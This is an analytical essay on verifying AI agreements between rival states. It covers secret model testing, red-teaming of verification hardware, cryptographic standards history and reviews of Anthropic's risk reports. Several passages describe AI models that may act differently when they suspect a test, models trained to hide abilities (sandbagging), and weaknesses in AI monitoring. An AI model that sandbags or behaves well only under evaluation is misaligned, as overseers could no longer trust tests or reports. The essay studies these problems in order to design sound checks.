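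The Prover will therefore want someone to check the test. But if a secret program does the checking, the Verifier will want someone to check that program, and so on. Harack and colleagues call this the problem of who watches the watchers. They suggest several ways to reduce it but don't claim to have solved it.

Experts from a neutral country could read the questions on the Prover's behalf. This is probably the easiest option to understand, but it requires people whom both governments trust and who can recognise a military question disguised as a safety question. The parties could also use public programs to examine private tests. A skilled Verifier might design a test to get past such a program, but this would take extra work.

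Another proposal is for the Verifier to declare exactly what its test measures. The parties would then replace random parts of the test with open equivalents they developed together. If the test then behaved very differently, the declaration was probably false. Such an exact declaration may be hard to write for something as broad as "helps with biological weapons".

The Verifier could also commit to its test, by giving the Prover a hash of it, before learning how the Prover will examine the test. The Verifier could not then adapt the test to the examination. But each examination method would work only once, because the Prover would have to reveal it afterwards and the Verifier could prepare for it next time.

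The Prover would keep the right to refuse a test, but refusing a reasonable one would look suspicious. Outsiders who could not read the test questions would find it hard to judge whether the refusal was justified. A treaty might therefore need a neutral panel to judge refusals, even if software did most of the checking.

### When a genuine result misleads

Cryptography can establish that a model gave certain answers during a test, but not that it would behave the same way at other times. Every hash, signature and proof would be correct even if the model refused dangerous requests because it detected signs of a test, then complied with similar requests from real users.

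The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, although the suspicion may not change its behaviour. METR, an independent evaluation group, had raised a related doubt in October, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

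Tests of skill have a similar weakness. Harack and colleagues argue that a test can only set a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often discover new abilities for months after its release. A model that fails to design a dangerous virus may be unable to do so, or the testers may not have asked in the right way. A state might also train a model to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would always notice.

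They suggest two partial remedies. Testers could apply the developer's training method to data they already understand, to estimate how capable its models should be. A model that scored far below the estimate would deserve a closer look. States could also limit models to a size somewhat below the smallest that experts think could pose a serious threat. The agreement would then depend less on tests, but states would have to give up some harmless models.

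Evidence from ordinary use would help too. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring every running copy of a model is critical for many agreements but difficult, because the Verifier would have to know about all the copies. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that site closely. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could also look at more than test scores. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this.

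### Agreeing on what the result means

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. It will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Two governments that allow different numbers of attempts could therefore report opposite results, both with valid proofs.

The two governments could also disagree about whether testers may switch off a model's safety filters, give it internet access or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They would have to decide who grades the answers and what score should delay a release, and AI has no unit of danger comparable to the kilotons in the nuclear test treaty.

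The Google trial avoided some of these problems because working groups at MLCommons, which included people from AVERI, had already defined the hazards and decided what counted as a violation. Singapore used its own questions, which suggests how much such definitions can vary between countries. The United States and China would struggle to agree on what counts as harmful political speech, for example, but might agree more easily on what counts as help with biological weapons.

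The two governments would have to make these choices before the test. In a confidential audit, both sides have to approve the scoring code before anything runs, and that code includes the rule for passing. If they left the rule open, each government could wait for the result and then choose the interpretation that suited it. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed in November would be a good place to start, since officials could compare definitions and pass marks without giving each other access to any model.

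## What happens when independent testers try to break the checks?

Most published checks on AI computing have been tested only against attacks their own designers thought of. Kimpson chose the five disguises for hidden training used to test the current monitor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-computation way to check which model produced an answer. The Prover uses hashes to commit to a record of the model's calculation, then reveals a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input. The designers tried several ways of faking such a record, and all failed.

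These results show that the methods can work, but they give a rival little reason to rely on them. Designers usually fix any weakness they see before publishing a check, so a published method nearly always passes its designer's tests. Those tests don't cover the attacks the designer missed, which are the ones that matter to a rival.

Designers also have to assume some things in order to study others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computing a power meter could reveal. It realistically lets the Prover control the workload, the number formats and the chips' clock speeds. But it also assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. The paper states both assumptions and leaves the second for other methods to verify. A state that wanted to cheat would probably start by trying to make one of them false.

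A red team is a group of people asked to attack a system to find its flaws. Some of this work can begin before anyone builds the system. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* asks readers to point out weaknesses in its plans, so that "red-teaming on the drawing board" can improve the design before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

### A proof of honest training that outsiders broke

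In 2021 Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, proposed proof-of-learning, a way for developers to show that they had trained a model. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data and settings used. A verifier would start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training, and check that the result was close to the next saved copy. The designers argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model honestly.

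In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China showed that a forger could produce a record that passed the check while using less computing than honest training needed. A year later, a group that included most of the check's original designers reported that forgeries could pass under a wide range of settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

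The designers were experts who had considered dishonest developers from the start, but their claim lasted only about a year once other experts had a reason to attack it. The failure did little harm because the models in these studies were small and nobody had yet relied on the method to enforce anything. If two governments had based an agreement on the method, each would have had to wonder how many of the other's past records were false.

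Baker and colleagues still include the idea in one of their six layers of verification, but they list detecting forged code and data among the unsolved engineering problems. The weakness also affects other methods, since *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* names proof-of-learning as one way to confirm that declared work really ran.

### When the attacker owns the building

Confidential computing is meant to hide a calculation from the machine's operator. Three academic studies published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, found that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat this protection on processors from Intel or AMD. TEE.fail, mostly by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also reported that the weakness undermined attestations from Nvidia's AI chips.

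Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical security at a site reduced the risk to its chips. These answers are reasonable for a business that rents computers from a large cloud company, because its main worry is a remote hacker or a dishonest employee, and the cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect.

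Under an international agreement, however, the state that might want to cheat also controls the building, the guards and the repair staff. It can take a server apart in private and study it for months. The studies showed that a product can do what its maker says and still be unsuitable for a treaty, because the makers had never promised protection against such an owner. With proof-of-learning, by contrast, testers had found a false claim.

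*AViD Workshop 2026* recommends putting the chips in enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. According to the paper, attestations from hardware inside an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough on their own against a state. Measurements from outside the machines would be harder to manipulate in some ways, and would give a cheating operator more signals to disguise. But the enclosures and sensors would also need testing by people with the same physical access as a host state.

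### How much have outsiders tested so far?

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the mid-2026 grades from the Verification SitRep, Amodo's assessment of the field's progress. The algorithms had made significant progress, but almost none of the work needed to turn them into a working system had. Amodo rated four parts of that work "not on track": the security of the computers that rerun declared work, the reporting of results, assurance that network taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

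Some published designs have the same gaps. Cankaya and colleagues explain in detail how to fingerprint a data centre's traffic, but leave the exact design of the recomputation facility and its procedures outside their paper's scope. A red team could attack their fingerprinting equipment now, but could not yet judge whether the whole process, from a customer's question to the Verifier's verdict, would hold up.

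Amodo's bleak assessment of recomputation is more believable because it goes against Amodo's commercial interest. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps and Karvonen and colleagues' method of scoring recorded answers. It would have had more to gain by reporting that the approach had already survived an attack.

### Lucid's testbed

Lucid, a start-up that also develops verification technology, is setting up a test meant to fill part of this gap. It is fitting its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Testers will attack the equipment while the servers do the institute's ordinary work. A monitor that works on a quiet laboratory machine may fail, or raise constant false alarms, on one that people are using.

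The equipment includes a small controller that starts before the server does, checks the software in the server's components and signs readings of the server's power use. The processors and AI chips attest to the software and the model they have loaded. A network device limits and measures traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer inside the cluster compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs, then issues a receipt linked to the previous one by a hash.

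Lucid starts from three claims that an operator might want to prove, and has set targets for some of them:

| Claim | Main evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A hardware identity for each server, checked against its physical location | Detect any unauthorised move |
| How the chips are used | The list of declared jobs, compared with power and network measurements | Estimate computing from power use to within 10% on H100 benchmarks; detect traffic above approved limits |
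| Which model is loaded | Attestation by the chips | No separate target |

Another target is to fix every software flaw rated high or critical on the usual severity scale that is found during the tests.

The division of labour is the most useful part of the design. Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute has technical authority over the attacks and writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, so the company can't prepare for particular attacks or rule out awkward ones. The two sides also agree before testing begins on how to publish the results, including failures.

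That promise makes a good result easier to believe. Without it, outsiders who heard nothing about a failure could not tell whether the system had withstood the tests or the company had withheld the report. The promise also protects Lucid somewhat, because everyone knows beforehand that the tests may find serious flaws.

Lucid still builds the product that the institute is testing, and it chose which claims to start with. Two of the targets are also less demanding than they sound. The target of fixing every serious flaw found would be easy to meet if the red team were weak and found few. The 10% target applies to benchmarks, which are known computing tasks, so meeting it would not show that the estimate stays accurate when an operator tries to mislead the Verifier. Even if the error really were 10%, it would amount to 10,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

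The third claim also relies most on the kind of attestation that the 2025 studies undermined. Lucid combines several layers of evidence so that no single component has to be trustworthy, and its testbed could show whether the other layers still catch a false attestation. This would be one of its most valuable results, because the secret model testing that OpenMined and Google tried in 2026 also depends on attestation.

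Lucid writes that its system "is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The company does not know how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips, more than 6,000 times as many as in the test. It expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices and proving that each one is properly installed. The system cannot detect work on chips that don't have the equipment. It measures and limits indirect leaks of information but cannot eliminate them.

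The testbed does not seem to have produced public results yet. Lucid gave itself 18 months to take important components from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed", so the lack of results is not a sign of trouble. Lucid also plans to quickly build recomputation systems for testers to attack in its partners' research clusters, which would begin work that Amodo found nobody had started.

### What would a pass prove?

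If the institute's team fails to break the system, it may be because the system has no serious flaws or because the team missed them. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw and report it. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and d the chance that the team would find and report it. After a pass, the chance that a flaw remains is:

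p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This assumes that the team never reports a flaw that isn't there. Some illustrative values show how the result varies:

| Chance that the team finds and reports a flaw | Flaw remains, if the chance was 50% before | Flaw remains, if the chance was 80% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 78% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |

For a new and complicated system, the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. Even after a fairly good team found nothing, a serious flaw would then be more likely than not. The advance promise to publish can also make a pass much stronger evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and a team has a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. If the company would suppress half of its bad reports, hearing of no failure would lower the chance of a flaw to 41%, compared with 29% if it published them all.

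Nobody knows d for a real red team, but there are ways to estimate it. Software testers sometimes plant known faults in a program and count how many the reviewers find. If a team found six out of ten, the estimate would be 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, since somebody had to think of them.

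The team's budget and time matter as much as its skill. Five testers working for three months would provide 15 person-months of labour. A state that assigned 50 people to the same system for two years would put in 80 times as much, and it would only need to succeed once. A pass therefore sets a rough lower limit on the effort needed to break a system. The result would be more useful if the testers reported how many people took part, how long they had, what equipment they used and whether they had the design documents.

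The result also applies only to the version the team attacked. If Lucid repairs a flaw, the repair may create another, so the institute would have to attack the repaired system before anyone could say it had passed. A new chip, a software update or a much larger installation would raise the same problem.

Even an unchanged system can become easier to break as attackers improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, recently beat the hardest simulated computer network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing AI hackers. According to the institute's account from December, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models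 did not have to open a sealed box or falsify a power meter's readings. But verification equipment contains a lot of software, and a red team's report from last year would be weak evidence of how well that software would withstand these models.

AI could also help defenders find more flaws before they install a device. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Skilled people had been attacking those programs for years, so long survival was no proof of safety. Speakers at the workshop also expected cheaper formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to show that a program or circuit meets its specification, to remove many vulnerabilities. Such a proof would stay valid longer than a red team's verdict, but it wouldn't cover mistakes in the specification or physical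 attacks that the specification left out.

### Would a rival accept somebody else's red team?

A red team that breaks a system can usually convince even people who distrust the team by repeating the attack in front of observers. If the team reports that it found nothing, outsiders have to trust that it was competent, tried hard and told them everything. In the formula, d therefore has to be the rival's own estimate of the chance that the team would find and report a flaw if there was one. If Beijing put that chance at only 10% for a European team, a pass would lower its estimate of the chance that the system has a flaw from 50% to just 47%.

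The institute that hosts Lucid's testbed is separate from the company, but a government funds it. Lucid has not named the institute, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its skills or loyalties. A Chinese official might suspect the testers of keeping their best discovery for their own intelligence service, as an American official would if Beijing funded the institute. Publishing the test plan afterwards would show what the team tried, but not whether it left anything out.

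Baker and colleagues call for red-teaming of developed proposals, and suggest that companies or intelligence agencies could do it, or that the US standards agency NIST could hold a contest. A rival has the least reason to believe what intelligence agencies report. A contest could attract a much wider range of attackers, including foreign teams if the organisers let them enter. But an American agency would choose the rules and the prize, and the most capable attackers might earn more by selling a flaw than by winning.

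Baker and colleagues go further for the network devices that would sit between AI chips, proposing that both sides vet them. Each government would then rely on people it had chosen itself. If the American and Chinese teams each had a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, and their chances were independent, both teams would miss only 16% of such flaws. The teams would probably have learned some of the same techniques, so the real figure would be higher. Even so, each government would know how hard its own team had tried, so it could give that team's verdict much more weight than a stranger's.

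Having each country's team try to break the equipment would work best if both countries planned to use it, because a flaw that let one cheat would let the other cheat too. A team that found such a flaw would have good reason to report it, since the rival's engineers might already know about it. But its government might prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use, especially if it thought the rival's team was less skilled. It could then approve the device, and the other government couldn't tell that approval from an honest one.

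## When does public review raise confidence between rivals, and when does it lower it?

Two governments that test a device in private can each suspect the other of hiding what it found. Publishing the design reduces this problem, because anyone can then look for flaws and neither government can count on being the only one to know of them. Cryptographers have long preferred published designs. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy had a full description of it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should need to stay secret. Governments have since tried both openness and secrecy, and several have had to decide whether to trust a cipher that a foreign intelligence service helped design.

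### A contest to replace a suspect cipher

In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, the first cipher that the US government published for general use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, advised on it. The key was shorter than in IBM's earlier design, and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen certain tables inside the cipher. Critics thought the key was too short and suspected that the tables hid a back door. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that the team had known of the method and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. For about 15 years, this secrecy had made a choice that strengthened the cipher look like possible sabotage. But the critics were right about the key. In 1998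 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a key in 56 hours.

In 1997 NIST, the US standards agency, opened a public contest to replace the Data Encryption Standard with a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Each team had to publish its full design and explain its choices. Fifteen designs from 12 countries qualified, and the teams spent the next two years attacking each other's work. Each team had a motive to find flaws in its rivals' designs and could not hide the flaws found in its own. Other cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry at the first conference, in August 1998. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report explaining why.

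The NSA also reviewed the AES finalists, but it did not design the winner, and anyone could repeat the public analysis. In 2003 the US government approved AES for its own classified information, which it would have been unlikely to do if it knew of a weakness that others might find. By 2011 the best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key was only about four times as fast as trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, but the attack does not affect the version in use.

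None of the contest's 15 entries came from China or Russia, and both countries still have their own national ciphers for official use. The contest is good evidence that open review can satisfy foreign experts and companies, but weaker evidence that a rival state would trust the result to protect its secrets.

### A number that nobody would explain

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random-number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The standard gave the complete algorithm, including two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, but no explanation of where Q came from.

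The generator keeps a secret number, s. It publishes most of the point sQ as its output and uses the point sP to make its next secret number. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed a conference what would happen if somebody knew a number e that linked the two fixed points:

if P = eQ, then sP = e(sQ)

Someone who knew e could try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part of sQ, multiply each by e, and use a little more output to see which was right. They would then have the generator's next secret number and could predict everything it produced afterwards. Working out e from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever picked the points could have chosen e first.

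Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone and could not show that anyone knew e. Users could generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones. NIST left Dual_EC in the standard for years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it later removed the generator from the standard.

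Emails that NIST later released show that one of its own cryptographers asked about the origin of Q in 2004. The reply was that the NSA had ruled out a more transparent way of choosing it, and that the person replying was not allowed to discuss the matter in public. Outsiders found the danger about a year after publication but had no way to make NIST act.

### Ciphers that passed every test and still failed

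In June 2013, three months before those newspaper reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices. It then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Researchers published dozens of papers on the ciphers without finding a practical attack on any full version.

Delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected anyway, as Reuters reported in September 2017. They wanted a fuller explanation of how the NSA had designed the ciphers, and some said they did not trust the designers after Dual_EC. The NSA dropped the weaker versions and published more of its reasoning, but the critics were not satisfied. In April 2018 the committee abandoned both ciphers. A different ISO committee, which deals with radio tags, standardised them later that year.

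The objectors' doubts were reasonable, because if an agency can hide a weakness that academics would miss, years of failed academic attacks are little evidence that there isn't one. But no further testing could have resolved those doubts, so the NSA had no clear way to win approval even if its ciphers were sound.

Customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG had far less evidence by which to judge its cipher machines. The company sold them to more than 120 countries, many of which valued its Swiss neutrality. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. The German service left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Customers could test the machines, but the agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary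 statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone noticed them. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

| Case | What outsiders could see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| AES | Full designs, the designers' reasons and each other's attacks | They could discredit an entry, though NIST made the final choice |
| Dual_EC | The full method, but not the origin of Q | They could only warn NIST and users |
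| Simon and Speck | Full designs, but a limited account of the reasoning | National delegations could refuse them |
| Crypto AG | The machines, but not the owners | They could stop buying |

Dual_EC and Simon came from the same agency, and both were open to inspection. Dual_EC stayed in the standard after reviewers raised a specific alarm about it, while ISO rejected Simon although nobody had broken it. The main difference was that the agency's reputation had worsened in between, though ISO's delegates also had votes. An AI monitoring device from a rival's laboratory would start with a reputation closer to Simon's than to Rijndael's.

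### Two weeks with an alarming result

In November 2026, outside experts had to judge a claim that sounded much worse than it was. An unreleased Claude model had found a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers and the basis of two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later so that others could check them.

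*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours spread before a panel of cryptographers had issued its first statement. The rumours began with an article in Nature on 26 November that speculated about a devastating breakthrough. A website then appeared for the new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It listed 21 respected cryptographers and a "forthcoming statement", but didn't indicate what the statement would say. People took the panel's existence as evidence of a catastrophe, which Knodel finds ironic because the cryptographers had formed it to give measured advice.

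CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November, the same day as the papers. It accepted that the attack was a real theoretical advance and estimated its practical effect. The attack's running time grows slowly as one measure of the problem, n, increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength in a different way. Against even their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the shortest version of AES has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Older attacks on the two standards are much faster, and even those are far from practical.

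Along with its reassurance, CIRG warned that it expected researchers to improve the attack soon and could not say whether the improvements would threaten systems in use. It advised users to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support and make their systems easy to change. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it too had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, but called on the cryptographic community to re-evaluate its projections.

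The assessment is useful to people who distrust Anthropic because they can repeat it. The papers are public, a computer has checked the proofs, and CIRG stated how much computation the attack needs, in figures that a Chinese cryptographer could recalculate. The panel would be less convincing to Beijing. None of its members lists an institution in China, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both of the standards that the attack threatens. That makes him unusually well qualified to judge the attack but also gives him a stake in the answer.

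Open scrutiny can also miss a serious flaw for years. In July 2026 Anthropic published a different attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to a newsletter from the company Qtonic Quantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. The reviewers had done nothing wrong, but they were weaker attackers than the one that came later.

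### Evidence that only the reviewer saw

Some evidence about AI safety will never be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

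Unpublished evidence can change reviewers' assessment of a company's safeguards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review for the evaluation group METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

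In METR's judgement, someone who had read only the public report would therefore have been too confident about the monitoring. The withheld examples changed the reasons for the overall verdict but not the verdict itself. The reasons matter because a low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not stay low as the models improve.

The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether the company's account was consistent but not whether it matched the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments and changed none of its conclusions. Readers know this because METR told them, but if Anthropic had blocked a damning review, they might never have known it existed.

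The terms were better about two weeks later for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers who couldn't see the evidence could at least tell where the gaps were. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

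Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, thinks this kind of expert judgement is not enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque opinions. The science is young, there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could check. An expert's private verdict therefore depends heavily on the expert's own views, which other people cannot examine.

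Her objection is even stronger between rival states. An American reader may know METR's record and give its verdict some weight, but a Chinese official has no particular reason to. Yet publishing everything would not address the company's concerns. Publishing the claims, the methods and any gaps, and showing the sensitive evidence to reviewers from both countries, would partly solve the problem.

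### Would openness help the cheats?

A state that wants to break an agreement can also read published research on verification. Scher, who catalogued ways to verify limits on AI research, acknowledges that such work "could serve as a guide for evaders". He published because he thought his paper would add little to evaders' abilities and that more detailed proposals were worth the risk. This reasoning is plausible for a general survey, but it would be harder to defend for a precise account of how to fool a sensor that inspectors were already using.

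Scher also notes that an agreement might ban some research that would endanger verification, such as work on training models across scattered sites. Outside testers could run into trouble under such a rule because their job is to find flaws in the checks. The agreement would need to explicitly permit them to look for flaws and specify whom they should tell.

Kerckhoffs's principle partly answers the worry about evaders. Attackers know how AES works, but this hardly helps them because they lack the key. A verification system can have something like a key too. For example, everyone may know that the Verifier will pick 3,200 records at random, but this does not help a state that cannot predict which ones. Harack and colleagues apply the same idea to model testing by recommending transparent infrastructure with secret test content.

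The principle has limits. A cipher's users can change a stolen key in seconds, but a power meter that misses certain kinds of work will keep missing them until someone replaces it. With a secret test, the Prover also needs someone to make sure the questions are not a cover for spying, as described earlier. Secrecy works best for things that are small, easy to replace and useless to a spy, such as the choice of samples. If a check would fail as soon as the other side understood it, a state with good intelligence services might defeat it even if it were never published.

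Flaws need different handling from methods because attackers can use a report of a flaw until engineers repair it. Security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish after a fixed delay, often 90 days. Anthropic did much the same with HAWK and the lattice results. Under a treaty, though, the maker might be one of the rivals. If American engineers learned of a flaw three months before their Chinese counterparts, Beijing would wonder what they had done with it in the meantime. Both governments would have to receive the report at the same time, even if the public had to wait.

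Publishing a list of flaws can also harm an agreement that works well enough, because domestic opponents, as Daley warns, can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. But secrecy is politically risky too, since the flaws may leak and opponents can then say that the government hid them. Open work can also help an agreement's supporters, as the American scientists' seismic stations in Kazakhstan did in 1986.

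Nor is a long list of flaws necessarily bad news. Suppose an American team finds 20 flaws in a device and a Chinese team, working separately, finds 15. If 12 of them are the same, the teams have probably found nearly everything. If only three are the same, each team has missed most of what the other found, and both have probably missed much more. A rough estimate of the total is:

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

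| Flaws found by both teams | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated number still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find and that both teams report everything. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easier flaws, so the number still hidden is likely to be higher than the estimate. Even a crude figure would give politicians a better basis for debate than the length of the list. Similarly, CIRG urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

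### What the reviews needed in order to work

No AI agreement between rivals has yet gone through public review, so any lessons have to come from analogies. These are imperfect because a monitoring device in a guarded building is harder for outsiders to test than a cipher, which anyone can test at home. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember scandals better than reviews that worked.

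The cases strongly suggest that public review raises confidence only if reviewers can force a change. Microsoft's researchers were right to worry about Dual_EC, but NIST could ignore them, and it did until a leak embarrassed it. In the AES contest, by contrast, a broken entry could no longer win. An AI agreement could give reviewers similar power by refusing to count a device's readings as evidence while a serious flaw remained unresolved. But a state could abuse that power. ISO's delegates rejected Simon and Speck without having to show a flaw, and a government that disliked being monitored could reject sound equipment in the same way. Requiring written reasons would not prevent this, but it would let other countries judge those reasons.

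The reviewed design also has to match the installed one, and the evidence for this is equally direct. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its firewalls. It chose its own Q and said that a second generator would scramble the output, which should have removed the danger. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. Outside researchers worked out that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, and that a programming mistake had kept the second generator's output from ever being used. Whoever chose the new Q could have read customers' private connections. Public debate about the official design would not have exposed the substitution. For AI equipment, inspectors would have to open randomly chosen devices, compare them with the published plans, and repeat this after every repair.

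It also seems wise not to let either side choose the reviewers alone. Crypto AG shows the risk of trusting a supplier because it comes from a neutral country, and the AES contest benefited from attackers whom no government had selected. These cases are good evidence for letting outsiders in, but much weaker evidence about how two hostile governments should pick a panel. CIRG's members organised themselves and serve in a personal capacity, but Anthropic decided which cryptographers would see its results early. A panel for an AI agreement might include people named by each government and others named by neither, all free to publish a dissent.

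Fixing publication rules beforehand is sensible but less well tested. Lucid has adopted such a rule for its testbed, and METR's terms improved between October and November. The rumours about lattice cryptography suggest that the timetable should be public too, because people assumed the worst before CIRG made its statement. Still, Anthropic never used its veto over METR's October review, so any damage from a veto in that case is hypothetical. No rival government is known to have believed a result because the rules for publishing it were fair.

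The evidence is weakest for time to repair flaws. HAWK's designers had several weeks' warning of the attack, but they used it to check the attack and then gave up the scheme, which nobody relied on yet. The lattice attack required no urgent repair. Both cases show that a short, private head start can produce a calmer and better-informed response, but neither involved replacing equipment in service. Replacing a faulty chip in the monitoring devices in every data centre might take years. If the two governments kept the flaw secret for that long, they would lose most of the benefit of open review, but if they published it at once, they could not rely on the devices. They would have to agree on substitute checks, such as more frequent inspections, before anyone found a flaw, because afterwards each would know which side the flaw favoured.
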